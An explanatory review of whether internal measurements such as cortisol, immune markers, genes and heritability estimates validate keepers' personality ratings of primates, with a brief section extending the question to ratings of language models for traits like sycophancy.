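# Biological and internal correlates as evidence for trait ratings of animals and language models

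## What it means to check a trait rating against an internal measurement

A trait rating is a score for how strongly a subject shows a described trait, given by someone who knows or observes the subject. Keepers, field workers and laboratory staff have rated chimpanzees, monkeys, dogs and other animals on traits such as fearful, sociable or dominant. More recently, researchers have collected ratings of language models on traits such as sycophantic or agreeable, often with a second language model as the rater. In both cases, a critic can ask whether the score describes the subject or only the rater's opinions. One way to check is to look for a correlate of the rating, meaning a measurement inside the subject that varies with the score, such as a hormone level, a pattern of inheritance, the size or activity of a brain region, or a direction in the numbers a language model computes.

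Researchers use the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire to rate apes and monkeys. It has 54 adjectives, each with a short description that ties the word to primate behavior. *Chimpanzee Personality and the Arginine Vasopressin Receptor 1A Genotype* (Wilson, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) gives the entry for "fearful": the subject "reacts excessively to real or imagined threats", and the signs include screaming, grimacing and running away. Raters score each trait from 1 (none or a negligible amount) to 7 (an extremely large amount), and must not discuss their scores with one another.

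Raters still agree fairly well on some items. In *Comparison of personality domains derived from personality ratings and behavioral observations*, Katayama, Nakamichi and Yamada (2026) had three people rate 32 free-ranging Japanese macaques. Agreement was .66 on "fearful" and .94 on "dominant", where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was zero on "anxious", which most people would consider close in meaning to "fearful".

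An agreement of .66 is respectable, but it doesn't show what the raters agree about. They may all have seen the same monkey flee from its rivals, or they may share a stereotype that small monkeys are timid and have applied it to the same monkey. People often judge a dog's personality by its appearance alone, according to Scientific American's *Don't Judge a Dog By Its Coat*. In *Observations versus assessments of personality*, Uher and Visalberghi (2016) compared the judgments of 49 raters with behavioral measurements of 150 capuchin monkeys and found substantial biases in the ratings, including stereotypes. They point out that raters work from memory and that high agreement shows only that people gave similar answers.

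Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, conclude that ratings are a valid way to measure animal personality. They studied 34 male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania and found that males rated higher for Dominance and lower for Conscientiousness held higher rank and sired more offspring. The raters were field researchers who had followed these chimpanzees for up to 35 years and must have known who deferred to whom, which may have influenced their ratings and so the finding about rank. The finding about siring success is harder to explain this way, because it rests partly on genetic data and held independently of a male's rank at the time.

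### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem earlier with tests for people. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score measures the trait it is named after. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic account, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". There is no single standard for measuring an attribute like proneness to anxiety, so the investigator has to say what the trait should and should not be associated with, and then check the whole pattern. Cronbach and Meehl call this system of expected relations a nomological network.

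"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives an invented example that includes a bodily measurement. Suppose a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition, and the sweat correlation alone can't settle which. In the example, the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These other correlations settle the question in favor of anxiety. The bodily measurement is one piece of evidence among several and gets no special weight.

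Checking a trait rating against an internal measurement helps test the rating's validity because the two methods are very different. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Two keepers who fill in the same form are using very similar methods, so their agreement is evidence of reliability. *Animal personality* (Carter, Feeney and colleagues) repeats a common comparison with an archer, whose arrows may land close together and still be far from the center of the target.

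A trait rating can correlate only weakly with another measure of the same trait, as it did in 1934 data on schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reprint. Classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between .63 and .78 with one another, although these are different traits. Each rating correlated only .10 to .16 with a word-association test for the same trait. Most of what the ratings had in common came from the classmates' general impression of a child, or from the rating method.

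A hormone assay and a trait rating have almost nothing in common as methods. If three keepers all believe that small monkeys are timid, their belief cannot alter the hormone content of a hair sample, so a correlation between their ratings and the hormone level needs another explanation. That explanation may not be the trait, because raters can see an animal's sex and age, and hormones differ by both. In the chimpanzees that Wilson and colleagues studied, males scored about half a standard deviation above females on Dominance. Any hormone that males have more of would correlate with Dominance ratings in such a group, even if the raters had noticed only each animal's sex. Researchers can adjust for sex, age and rank if they have recorded them, but not for unrecorded features of an animal's appearance.

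### Five tests of a correlate

A correlate supports a rating more strongly if researchers measured it independently of the rating and it varies across the same subjects. The support is also stronger if they predicted the link in advance, and if the link is specific to the trait and replicates.

A correlate is not independent of a rating if the rater's opinion influences it. For example, a keeper who rated a monkey as fearful might also decide when to draw its blood, and tend to do it when the monkey is already agitated. The monkey's level of cortisol, a stress hormone, would then match the rating because the keeper influenced both. When Katayama and colleagues compared ratings with behavior, they guarded against this kind of influence by having an author who was not one of the three raters record the monkeys' behavior.

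The correlate also has to vary among the rated animals. Some chimpanzees have a stretch of DNA called DupB near the gene for a receptor of vasopressin, a hormone involved in social behavior, and others lack it. Humans and the other great apes do not vary in this respect, so DupB could correlate with ratings in chimpanzees but not in gorillas. Comparisons between species have a similar weakness. Prairie voles, which form strong partner preferences, differ near this gene from montane voles, which do not, but that difference cannot predict which prairie voles a rater will call sociable. The link between the DNA difference and partner preference also failed to hold up when researchers looked at 21 vole species.

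An unpredicted link deserves much less weight than a predicted one. Wilson and colleagues tested nine trait scores against DupB, after earlier studies had pointed to links with dominance and conscientiousness. They found that chimpanzees with no copy of DupB scored higher on extraversion, the opposite of what one would expect from a gene with a role in social behavior. The link was significant only in an analysis that adjusted for sex and for the interaction of sex with the gene. Wilson and colleagues are right to advise caution. With nine traits and several ways to analyze each, some correlation is likely to turn up by chance, and researchers can usually think of an explanation afterward.

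Sweating palms are not a specific measure, because they accompany more than one state. Campbell and Fiske formally require a measure to correlate more strongly with the trait it is meant to capture than with other traits. Tests of "social intelligence" lost credibility because they correlated no better with one another than with tests of general mental alertness. The item "fearful" is open to the same problem. In the macaque ratings, it correlated strongly with "submissive" and "timid", all at the low end of the Dominance scale, and only weakly with the scale that Katayama and colleagues named Anxiety. A hormone that marks low rank would therefore correlate with "fearful" in that group even if it had nothing to do with fear.

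DupB's link with personality has replicated poorly. Two studies, of 83 and 116 chimpanzees, found that the link differed between males and females. Wilson and colleagues did not find this difference in 129 chimpanzees. They still did not find it when they repeated the analysis without the orphaned chimpanzees from Guinea, and with trait scores built as in one of the earlier studies.

### Correlation and intervention

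Besides measuring the internal state, a researcher can intervene to change it and see whether the trait changes too. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than a retest after events the researcher didn't control. In one of their examples, patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on a maze test by the psychologist Porteus but not on ordinary verbal tests. Porteus argued from this that the maze was the better measure of planfulness.

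Researchers have also manipulated vasopressin directly. High-ranking Syrian hamsters scent-mark more than others, and Wilson and colleagues review work in which injecting vasopressin into the hypothalamus increased the marking. A drug that blocks the vasopressin receptor reduced aggression in males. The chimpanzee studies, by contrast, only compare animals born with different versions of a gene. The injection rules out explanations that a correlation can't, for example that high rank raises the hormone and not the other way round.

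A trait rating is a claim about differences that already exist between individuals, so an intervention alone is not enough to support it. If a vasopressin injection makes a hamster mark more, that does not prove that the hamsters that mark most in an undisturbed colony have more vasopressin, and the dose may be far outside the natural range. The best support would be a natural correlation together with an experiment in which ratings shift after treatment, with raters who do not know which animals were treated.

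### Measurement error and sample size

We should not expect even a good correlate to match a trait perfectly. *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution* (Réale, Reader and colleagues, 2007) describes a simple model in which genes act on hormones and nerves, which in turn produce behavior. Even when exactly the same genes affect a hormone and a behavior, the two correlate imperfectly across individuals because the environment also affects them. A behavior that depends on several hormones correlates less with any one of them.

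Measurement error then shrinks the correlation further. Psychologists call this attenuation, and a short formula gives its size:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of rating × reliability of correlate)

A true correlation (r) of .5 between a trait rating and a hormone level would be strong by the standards of this field, but measurement error makes the observed correlation smaller. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects stable differences between subjects rather than error. If the rating has a reliability of .75 and a single hormone sample has a reliability of .3, the expected observed r is .5 times the square root of .75 × .3, or about .24. An 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level requires roughly 135 subjects, compared with 29 if both measurements were free of error.

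By the same arithmetic, a study of 20 animals has about a 17 percent chance of detecting the link. A correlation in a sample that small must be at least .44 to be significant, so any study that detects the link will report a correlation at least 1.8 times the expected .24. Even if the trait and the hormone were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would average only .47 with these reliabilities, and a study of 20 animals would detect it little more than half the time. A null result from such a study is therefore hardly evidence against the rating, and a single positive result is weak evidence for it.

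Small samples can still be useful when both measures are reliable and the link between them is strong. In *Personality assessment in the Great Apes*, Uher and Asendorpf (2008) compared behavior measures, behavior ratings and adjective ratings in 20 zoo apes and reported substantial agreement between the methods. A sample of 20 has a good chance of detecting correlations of about .6 or higher. For a noisy hormone, taking more samples from each animal often helps more than adding animals. If the errors are independent, averaging five samples raises reliability from .3 to about .68 and reduces the number of animals needed from 135 to about 60.

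Attenuation also makes a null result weaker evidence against trait ratings than it may seem. Katayama and colleagues found no consistent association between rated traits and recorded behavior in their macaques, but the seven behaviors they kept had a mean repeatability of only .29 over two years. A true correlation of .5 between "fearful" and a behavior that unstable would show up as about .22, and a sample of 32 would usually be too small to detect it.

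Researchers sometimes rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. For courtesy in the 1934 schoolchildren, this raises .13 to about .27. The corrected figure needs careful interpretation when the trait is measured by ratings, because a stereotype the raters share makes them agree and so counts as reliable variation. The formula estimates the correlate's link with whatever the raters agree on, including the stereotype.

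### Why language models raise the same question

Two language models that rate a third for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, may agree because they learned from similar text, much as two keepers may agree because they share a stereotype. But it is far easier to measure the inside of a language model than the inside of a monkey. Anyone who has the model's files can read its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text. The same text gives the same numbers each time, apart from small rounding differences, so the reliability of the correlate for a given text is close to 1. With the true r and the rating reliability from the hormone example, the observed r would be about .43, and about 40 cases would be enough to detect it. Researchers can also alter the activations directly and see whether the behavior changes, which is slow and invasive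 to do in an animal. It is harder to decide what counts as a case. Forty responses from one model are forty measurements of a single subject, so they can support a rating of the responses more easily than a rating of the model.

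## Cortisol and other stress measures

In *A physiological profile approach to animal temperament*, McMahon, Youatt and Cavigelli (2022) reviewed 145 papers on temperament and physiology and found that most examined a single bodily system, usually the HPA axis, which controls the release of the stress hormone cortisol. The results fit poorly with the simple expectation that, if trait ratings are accurate, animals rated as fearful or nervous will have more cortisol than those rated as calm or confident. Part of the reason is that "more cortisol" can mean several things, and different studies have measured different ones.

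### How the HPA axis works

The hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal (HPA) axis is named after the hypothalamus, the pituitary gland and the adrenal glands. Kohn (2016), in *Behavioral and dominance rank effects on the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis and immune system*, describes how it responds to a threat. Brain regions that handle memory and emotion, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, react to the threat and signal to the hypothalamus, which releases corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH). Small blood vessels carry CRH to the pituitary, which releases a second hormone, ACTH, into the general circulation. When ACTH reaches the adrenal glands, their outer layer makes cortisol and releases it into the blood. Cortisol frees up energy and holds back digestion, growth and reproduction.

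Cortisol also limits its own production. It binds to receptors in the pituitary, the hypothalamus and other parts of the brain, which reduces the release of ACTH within minutes and for several hours afterward. Researchers test this feedback with dexamethasone, a synthetic hormone that acts on the same receptors. After an injection, an animal with strong feedback makes much less cortisol, while one with weak feedback keeps making it.

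A single monkey has at least four cortisol scores, which may not agree: its baseline level, the size of its daily fall, its rise after a stressor and its suppression after dexamethasone. Kohn gave 45 female rhesus macaques two dexamethasone tests, one lasting 4.5 hours and the other overnight, and the drop in cortisol on one test was unrelated to the drop on the other (r between −.10 and .01). If two tests of feedback in the same animals don't agree, neither can be treated as a measure of the whole stress system. Low cortisol isn't a sure sign of calm either. Some stress-related illnesses, such as depression, often go with high cortisol, but post-traumatic stress disorder and chronic fatigue syndrome go with reduced production.

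### What blood, urine and hair samples measure

A blood sample measures cortisol at one moment, and cortisol depends heavily on the time of day. In Kohn's macaques it fell from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Catching an animal to take the blood also raises its cortisol. If a team samples a colony over one morning and the nervous monkeys are the hardest to catch, their samples will come last, after the daily rhythm has lowered their cortisol and the chase has raised it. Either effect could produce a correlation with "nervous" that is unrelated to the animals' usual state. Kohn reduced these errors by training the monkeys to leave their groups for blood draws, taking samples at fixed hours and finishing within 10 minutes of someone entering the animal area.

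Cortisol passes from the blood into saliva, urine, feces and hair. Monkeys can learn to give saliva voluntarily, so researchers don't have to capture them. *Salivary cortisol captures endocrine response to an acute stressor* (2024), a study of captive capuchins, warns that cortisol changes show up later in saliva than in blood, by an interval that probably differs between species. Cortisol builds up in urine from the time the animal last emptied its bladder, so a urine sample smooths out short peaks.

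Hair takes up cortisol as it grows, so a strand a few centimeters long reflects weeks or months. In principle, this suits trait ratings better, because a rating also summarizes a long period, and the hour of the day or a few minutes of struggle makes little difference. But Phillips, Tukan and Rigodanzo (2018), in *Quantification of hair cortisol concentration in common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)*, found highly discrepant values in earlier work on marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, and noted that laboratories had used different techniques. A hair sample also can't distinguish a monkey with a high baseline from one with a normal baseline and many stressful days.

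### Studies that compared ratings with cortisol

Capitanio, Mendoza and Bentson (2004) compared ratings of adult male rhesus macaques with cortisol in their blood at different times of day. The results depended on the time of day, according to the summary in *Common marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) personality, subjective well-being, hair cortisol level* (Inoue-Murayama, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2018). Males rated low on confidence had lower cortisol in the morning and did not show the usual afternoon decline. More excitable males had lower cortisol in the afternoon. Sociability was unrelated to cortisol. Morning samples alone would have shown higher cortisol in confident males, the opposite of what most people would guess.

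Byrne and Suomi measured reactivity, the rise in cortisol after a stressor, in capuchins. As expected, monkeys rated as confident tended to have smaller rises, and monkeys rated as fearful had larger ones. This doesn't replicate the macaque result, but it is compatible with it, because a confident animal could have both a high morning baseline and a small response to stress.

Inoue-Murayama and colleagues measured cortisol in hair. Their subjects were 77 captive marmosets in Kobe, 68 of them male. Two or three keepers rated each marmoset on the 54-item questionnaire that Wilson and colleagues used for chimpanzees. The keepers' agreement on "anxious" was below zero, so the team dropped the item, which had also been unreliable in the Japanese macaques. The remaining items formed three scales, and the reliability of the keepers' average score was .64 for Dominance, .70 for Sociability and .50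 for Neuroticism, which includes "timid" and "fearful".

Marmosets with higher ratings for Sociability had more cortisol in their hair (r = .43, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .19 to .63). The team had expected less, based on earlier work on rhesus macaques, vervet monkeys and capuchins. The correlation for Neuroticism was also in the opposite direction from the one expected (r = −.27), although it was not quite significant. Attenuation cannot explain the reversed sign. The confidence interval for Neuroticism runs from −.50 to .00, which almost excludes the positive correlation expected between a stress hormone and a timid, fearful temperament.

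The team suggests that marmosets differ from other monkeys because of their social system. Marmosets breed cooperatively, and subordinates have lower cortisol than dominant animals, whereas in many other species subordinates have as much or more. This explanation is reasonable, but the team proposed it after seeing the result, and the data do not fit it very well. Only four of the subjects lived in a family group, and most of the rest lived with male peers. If rank had produced the pattern, marmosets rated high on Dominance should have had more cortisol, but they tended to have less (r = −.30, not significant after correction for the number of tests). The team couldn't check whether rank explained the pattern because it had detailed information on rank for only four animals.

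Hair cortisol also correlated .33 with the keepers' ratings of how happy the marmosets were. This result was not significant after correction either, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that hair cortisol measures chronic stress. Perhaps sociable marmosets experience more harmless excitement, which raises their cortisol. In that case, the Sociability ratings may be valid, and the researchers' expectation about cortisol was wrong. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argued that when a psychological test does not show a predicted relation, the fault may be in the test or in the theory that produced the prediction.

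The width of the confidence intervals implies that only about 53 of the marmosets had usable cortisol values. Capitanio, Mendoza and Cole (2011), in *Nervous temperament in infant monkeys is associated with reduced sensitivity of leukocytes*, studied a much larger sample of 1,507 infant rhesus macaques aged three to four months. The researchers separated each infant from its mother for 25 hours, gave it a series of behavioral tests and drew blood four times. At the end, the observer who had watched and handled the infant rated it on 16 adjectives. The Nervous scale combines "nervous", "fearful" and "timid" with the reverse of "calm" and "confident".

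Two hours after the separation, nervous and calm infants had similar cortisol levels. Capitanio and colleagues think the shock of separation may have been strong enough to hide any difference related to temperament. The nervous infants had higher cortisol in the other three samples, which the team took in the afternoon, after dexamethasone, and after an injection of ACTH. The difference after dexamethasone suggests that the nervous infants had weaker negative feedback on cortisol release.

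The effect is in the expected direction and comes from a very large sample, but it is tiny. The published statistics correspond to correlations of .07 to .09, which explain less than 1 percent of the variation in cortisol. A study with 53 animals would have about a one in ten chance of detecting a correlation that small. With reliabilities of .5 for the rating and .3 for a single blood sample, correcting for attenuation raises an observed correlation of .09 to a true correlation of about .23.

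The rating and the cortisol measurement also came from the same stressful day. An infant that happened to take the separation badly would have looked nervous to the observer and had high cortisol, even if it was usually calm. The study is therefore better evidence that raters can recognize a distressed infant than that they can identify a lasting trait.

### Ratings and the immune system

The infant study mainly tested whether a nervous temperament makes immune cells less sensitive to cortisol, as chronic stress can. Cortisol normally increases the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in the blood, so Capitanio and colleagues predicted a weaker link between cortisol and white-cell counts in nervous infants. They divided the sample into tenths by Nervous score. Cortisol and neutrophil counts had positive correlations that were significant or nearly so in the six least nervous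 tenths, but no significant correlation in the four most nervous tenths.

This result supports the rating because the team had predicted it and an observer's stereotype could hardly have produced it. But the effect explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in neutrophil counts, and the prediction failed for the other two main types of white cell, lymphocytes and monocytes. Earlier studies found different patterns. In adult monkeys, living in unstable groups removed the link with cortisol only for lymphocytes, and in people, loneliness removed it for all three types. Capitanio and colleagues suggest that differences in sampling might explain this, or, more speculatively, that each kind of stress produces its own pattern. Until someone correctly predicts which cell type will show the effect, it is hard to count these studies as replications of one another.

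Capitanio and colleagues also checked whether the result was specific to nervousness by adding their other three scales, Gentle, Vigilant and Confident, to the analysis. The result did not change. However, this check is limited because Gentle correlated −.68 with Nervous, and the analysis did not test whether the link between cortisol and neutrophils also varied with an infant's Gentle score. If it did, the result might reflect gentleness as much as nervousness.

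In *Social temperament and lymph node innervation* (2008), Sloan, Capitanio and colleagues compared ratings with the anatomy of lymph nodes, where immune cells gather to respond to infection. Nerves of the sympathetic system, which prepares the body for action, enter these nodes. They counted the points where the nerves release their transmitter in 13 nodes from seven adult male rhesus macaques. These release points were 2.8 times as dense in nodes from monkeys rated low in Sociability as in nodes from monkeys rated high. The nodes from low-rated monkeys also made more of a growth factor that keeps such nerves alive. Nerves around the blood vessels did not differ between the two groups.

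Of the studies in this group, this one kept its ratings and biological measurements most independent of each other. Observers rated the monkeys in large outdoor enclosures, surgeons removed the lymph nodes more than two and a half years later, and the people who counted the nerve endings did not know which monkeys had been rated sociable. The sociable monkeys also made and received significantly more approaches in coded observations of behavior, which supports the ratings.

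The study's weakness is its small sample, with three monkeys in the sociable group and four in the other. Sloan and colleagues report a p-value below .0001, but that analysis used 4,574 small squares of tissue, and squares from the same monkey are not independent. With groups this small, chance alone would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, about 6 percent of the time. When the team used one average per animal, the correlation was −.64 and not significant (p = .12). It became significant only after they removed an outlier. They had also chosen the monkeys from the top and bottom thirds of the Sociability range, which makes a correlation look stronger than it would be in an ordinary group. The finding is interesting enough to repeat with 40 monkeys, but for now it supports Sociability ratings only weakly.

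### What a count of papers shows

Many of these studies are small, so it helps to look at the literature as a whole. McMahon and colleagues sorted their 145 papers by trait and bodily system, and counted how many reported a significant positive link, a significant negative link or no significant link. The counts combine ratings with coded behavior and behavior tests, cover animals from fish to primates, and exclude experiments that manipulated physiology. The table gives the number of papers for four traits, with the total number of animals in brackets.

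| Trait | HPA measure | Positive | Negative | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Baseline | 7 (545) | 7 (462) | 22 (2,716) |
| Exploration | Reactivity | 7 (1,633) | 23 (1,420) | 5 (217) |
| Boldness | Baseline | 1 (50) | 4 (109) | 7 (481) |
| Boldness | Reactivity | 6 (274) | 6 (289) | 9 (3,939) |
| Sociability | Baseline | 1 (77) | 4 (70) | 1 (58) |
| Sociability | Reactivity | 0 | 2 (43) | 3 (279) |
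| Aggression | Baseline | 7 (235) | 4 (259) | 1 (30) |
| Aggression | Reactivity | 7 (466) | 8 (284) | 2 (74) |

A count like this ignores the size of the effect. A correlation of .30 counts as "none" in a study of 30 animals but as "positive" in a study of 60, because it is statistically significant only in the larger study. The 22 papers that found no link between exploration and baseline cortisol therefore don't show that no link exists. If the true correlation were .24 everywhere and every study had 50 animals, about six in ten studies would still find no significant link.

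However, small samples cannot explain the split between positive and negative results. If the true correlation were .24 everywhere, a significant negative result would almost never occur. If it were zero everywhere, about one of the 36 papers on exploration and baseline cortisol should report a significant result in each direction, but the review found seven of each. Either the link runs in opposite directions in different species or settings, or researchers have tried several analyses and published the ones that gave significant results. The results for aggression and baseline cortisol look especially suspicious. Eleven of the 12 papers found a significant link, with an average of about 45 animals each, but the direction varied between papers.

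The clearest pattern is between exploration and reactivity. 23 papers found that more exploratory animals have a smaller cortisol response, and only seven found a larger one. But those seven papers include more animals in total than the other 23. McMahon and colleagues therefore say only that exploratory animals have either dampened or heightened reactivity. A meta-analysis that averaged the effect sizes and gave larger studies more weight might support either result.

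The review suggests that primates high in Sociability tend to have lower baseline cortisol. Four papers with 70 animals in total support this. The one paper against it has 77 animals and is presumably the marmoset study. The four supporting papers average fewer than 20 animals each, so they probably overstate whatever link there is.

### Moving monkeys between ranks

Even a reliable correlation would not show whether temperament affects cortisol or cortisol affects temperament. McMahon and colleagues note that injecting CRH into the brains of rodents makes them explore less, so stress hormones can at least change behavior for a short time. Something in the animal's social life might also affect both. Suarez-Jimenez and colleagues (2012) summarize research in which low-ranking primates generally have higher cortisol and behave more anxiously. If low rank causes both, it could produce a correlation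 between ratings of "fearful" and cortisol even if neither temperament nor cortisol affects the other.

Kohn's experiment tested the effect of rank directly. The 45 female macaques lived in nine groups of five. Females who join such groups first usually become dominant, so the researchers could largely set each monkey's rank by the order in which they introduced her. After about a year, they formed nine new groups from females who had held similar ranks, putting five former leaders together, for example. Of the 45 females, 36 changed position, and a female's rank in the second group was unrelated to her rank in the first.

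The personality dimensions in this experiment came from coded behavior rather than from ratings. Observers recorded ten kinds of behavior over 398 hours, and a statistical procedure combined them into three dimensions. Females high on "social approachability" spent less time alone and received more approaches and grooming. Females high on "boldness" were more aggressive, less submissive and more likely to approach others. "Anxiousness" consisted of scratching and self-grooming.

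Females who rose in rank became more approachable and much bolder, but their anxiousness did not change. After adjusting for rank and age, Kohn found that boldness in the first group predicted boldness in the second (.45). The figure for anxiousness was .36 and not quite significant, and approachability did not carry over (.08). A researcher who had studied only the first group might well have called approachability a stable trait, though it depended mostly on a female's groupmates.

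The result for boldness is partly due to overlap between the measures. Kohn scored rank by who threatened and who gave way, and aggression and submission also contribute to boldness, so a female who starts winning her encounters scores higher on both. Approachability has no such overlap with rank, so it provides stronger evidence that social position shapes behavior.

Rising in rank also changed the HPA axis. Dexamethasone suppressed cortisol more strongly in females who had moved up, in both the short and the overnight test, but their daily fall in cortisol did not change. Rank therefore affected both behavior and hormone regulation in the same animals, as it must if a shared social cause explains the link between them. The researchers had arranged the ranks, so the females' original temperaments cannot account for the change.

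The experiment doesn't prove that ratings would have moved in the same way. Raters might allow for a change in a monkey's circumstances, particularly if they had known her for years, but the items on the usual scales make this doubtful. *An Exploration of the Relationships Among Facial Dimensions, Age, Sex, Dominance Status* reports that the Confidence scale for rhesus macaques includes "fearful", "submissive" and "cautious", all scored in reverse, so a monkey who gives way to everyone will score low whatever her temperament. It also reports only a low correlation between rated Anxiety and dominance status, which fits Kohn's finding that anxiousness did not follow rank. A correlation between cortisol and rated Anxiety would therefore be harder to attribute to rank than one between cortisol and rated Confidence.

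The word "anxious" means different things in different studies. In Capitanio and colleagues' study, infants rated as nervous scratched and groomed themselves less than calm infants when a stranger approached, but Kohn defined anxiousness by these two behaviors. The hormone results also disagree. Dexamethasone suppressed cortisol less in the nervous infants but more in Kohn's anxious adult females, at least 1.5 hours after the injection. The difference in age or timing may be responsible, or the two studies may have measured different traits with similar names.

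### The same cortisol profile in different baboons

Rank does not fully explain hormone differences either. *Styles of Male Social Behavior and Their Endocrine Correlates* (Ray and Sapolsky, 1992) found that among wild olive baboons in Africa, only dominant males with certain styles of behavior had the hormone profile associated with dominance in stable hierarchies. Males who were closely involved with fertile females, or who often groomed and interacted peacefully with other females and infants, had low baseline cortisol and a small response to stress. Males who were good at distinguishing a rival's serious threats from minor ones also had low baseline cortisol.

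This supports trait measures, since something about the individual mattered beyond his position. But Ray and Sapolsky also found that the three styles were independent of one another. A male could be affectionate with infants and poor at judging threats, or the reverse, and have low cortisol in both cases. Low cortisol can't confirm that a rater was right to call a baboon sociable, because a shrewd but unsociable baboon might have it too. Ray and Sapolsky identified these styles from observed behavior, as in Kohn's study, so the finding is only indirect evidence about ratings.

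A correlation with cortisol is therefore better evidence that raters noticed something real about the animals than that they noticed the trait they were asked about. Ratings of "fearful" that correlate with cortisol might reflect a fearful temperament, low rank or a stressful week. Adjusting for rank helps, but it would also remove part of the effect the researcher is looking for if temperament helps males gain rank, as Weiss and colleagues' study of chimpanzees suggests it may.

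Kohn's design could separate these explanations if someone added ratings to it. One set of raters would score each monkey in her first group, and a second set, who had never seen that group, would score her in the next. The researchers would also measure cortisol in her hair from each period. If a monkey's ratings and cortisol both stayed much the same when her rank changed, that would be much stronger evidence for a trait than any of the correlations so far. If both changed with her rank, the raters would have been describing her position.

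## Heritability and single genes

A macaque's genetic relatedness to other macaques is fixed, unlike her cortisol, which may change when her rank changes. If close relatives receive more similar ratings than distant ones, the raters have probably noticed something more lasting than temporary stress. Researchers have used this argument to support ratings of chimpanzees, bonobos and marmosets, and some have also looked for particular genes associated with high or low scores.

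### How a family tree gives an estimate

Heritability is the share of the variation in a score, in one population, that goes with additive genetic differences:

h² = additive genetic variance / total variance

Genetic differences are additive when the effects of separate genes add up, so offspring fall midway between their parents on average. The total variance also includes the effects of particular gene combinations, upbringing, current surroundings and rater error.

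Heritability describes a population, not an individual, so an h² of .24 for Dominance does not mean that a quarter of one chimpanzee's dominance came from its parents. Heritability can also change while the genes stay the same. If every zoo kept its apes the same way, the environment would cause less variation and h² would rise.

Researchers usually estimate h² with a pedigree model, which geneticists call the "animal model". They calculate the relatedness of every pair of animals, which is .5 for full siblings or a parent and its offspring, .25 for half-siblings and 0 for unrelated animals. They then assume that the covariance between two animals' scores equals their relatedness times the additive genetic variance, and estimate the variance that best fits all the scores. They can also include sex, age or housing in the model.

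The resemblance between relatives is faint. If h² is .24, the scores of full siblings should correlate only .12, and those of half-siblings .06.

The argument for treating heritability as evidence of validity starts from a keeper who fills in the questionnaire at random. Sisters would then be no more alike than strangers, and h² would be about zero. Random error in a useful rating lowers h² as well. If the raters' errors do not themselves run in families, then:

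h² of rating = reliability × h² of what the raters agree on

An h² well above zero therefore means that at least part of the score is not random error.

### Estimates for chimpanzees and macaques

Weiss, King and Figueredo (2000), in *The heritability of personality factors in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, used a simpler method than the pedigree model. They took every possible pair of zoo chimpanzees and squared the difference between the two scores. If R is relatedness, V_A the additive genetic variance and V_E all other variance, the expected result is:

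squared difference = 2V_E + 2V_A(1 − R)

The more a trait depends on additive genetic differences, the faster the squared difference between two chimpanzees' scores shrinks as their relatedness rises. The analysis also included whether the two chimpanzees lived in the same zoo, which had a negligible effect. Of six factors, only Dominance was significantly heritable, with an h² of .63.

Wilson and colleagues used the pedigree model on their 129 chimpanzees in Japan and Guinea. They found some heritability in every trait, but their estimates were lower, from .13 to .44 with a median of .24. For Dominance they estimated .21 to .24, and the widest 95 percent interval ended at .44, well below the earlier .63. They suggest that the statistical method explains the difference, since theirs works better with small samples. But they knew both parents of only 68 animals, and the interval for Extraversion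 ran from .10 to .76.

Even a complete family tree may contain few close relatives. *Early social rearing, the V1A arginine vasopressin receptor genotype, and autistic traits*, by Weiss, Wilson and Hopkins, covers 121 rated chimpanzees at the Yerkes primate center in Atlanta. Of the 7,260 pairs they form, 5,513 had no known relationship, 345 had a relatedness of exactly .25, and only 101 had a relatedness of exactly .5. The heritability estimate therefore depends heavily on a few hundred pairs. For a scale of autistic traits, it was .28, with an interval from .04 to .56.

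The intervals in both pedigree studies exclude zero, but this is weaker evidence of heritability than it seems. A variance cannot be negative, and the method uses a prior in which the genetic variance is above zero, so its interval would exclude zero even for a rating unrelated to family.

A much larger study of macaques avoids this problem, although it used coded behavior instead of ratings. Fox, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Infant inhibited temperament in primates predicts adult behavior*, analyzed 4,433 infant rhesus macaques from a multigenerational family tree. They classed an infant as inhibited if it was less active and less emotionally expressive than average over two days of testing. The heritability of this score was .19 with a standard error of .027, so the true value is very unlikely to be zero. A similar heritability in the ape ratings would be unsurprising, but samples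 of about 120 are too small to measure it with any precision.

### What relatives share besides genes

Relatives often live in the same zoo, grow up with the same mother and are rated by the same keepers. Staes, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Bonobo personality traits are heritable and associated with vasopressin receptor gene 1a*, tested how much these shared conditions matter. Keepers and others who knew the animals rated 154 bonobos, about 80 percent of the captive population in Europe and the United States. Observers also recorded the behavior of 46 bonobos in six European zoos, partly in experiments with a model leopard, strange food and puzzles.

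Staes and colleagues estimated each heritability twice, first from relatedness alone and then in a fuller model. The fuller model could also include an animal's group, mother, age and sex, and, for coded behavior, its rank.

| Trait | Measure | h², relatedness only | h², fuller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | Rating | .30 | .08 |
| Conscientiousness | Rating | .21 | .13 |
| Openness | Rating | .31 | .09 |
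| Attentiveness | Rating | .28 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | Rating | .25 | .11 |
| Extraversion | Rating | .17 | .08 |
| Sociability | Coded behavior | .58 | .13 |
| Openness | Coded behavior | .40 | .06 |
| Boldness | Coded behavior | .24 | .09 |
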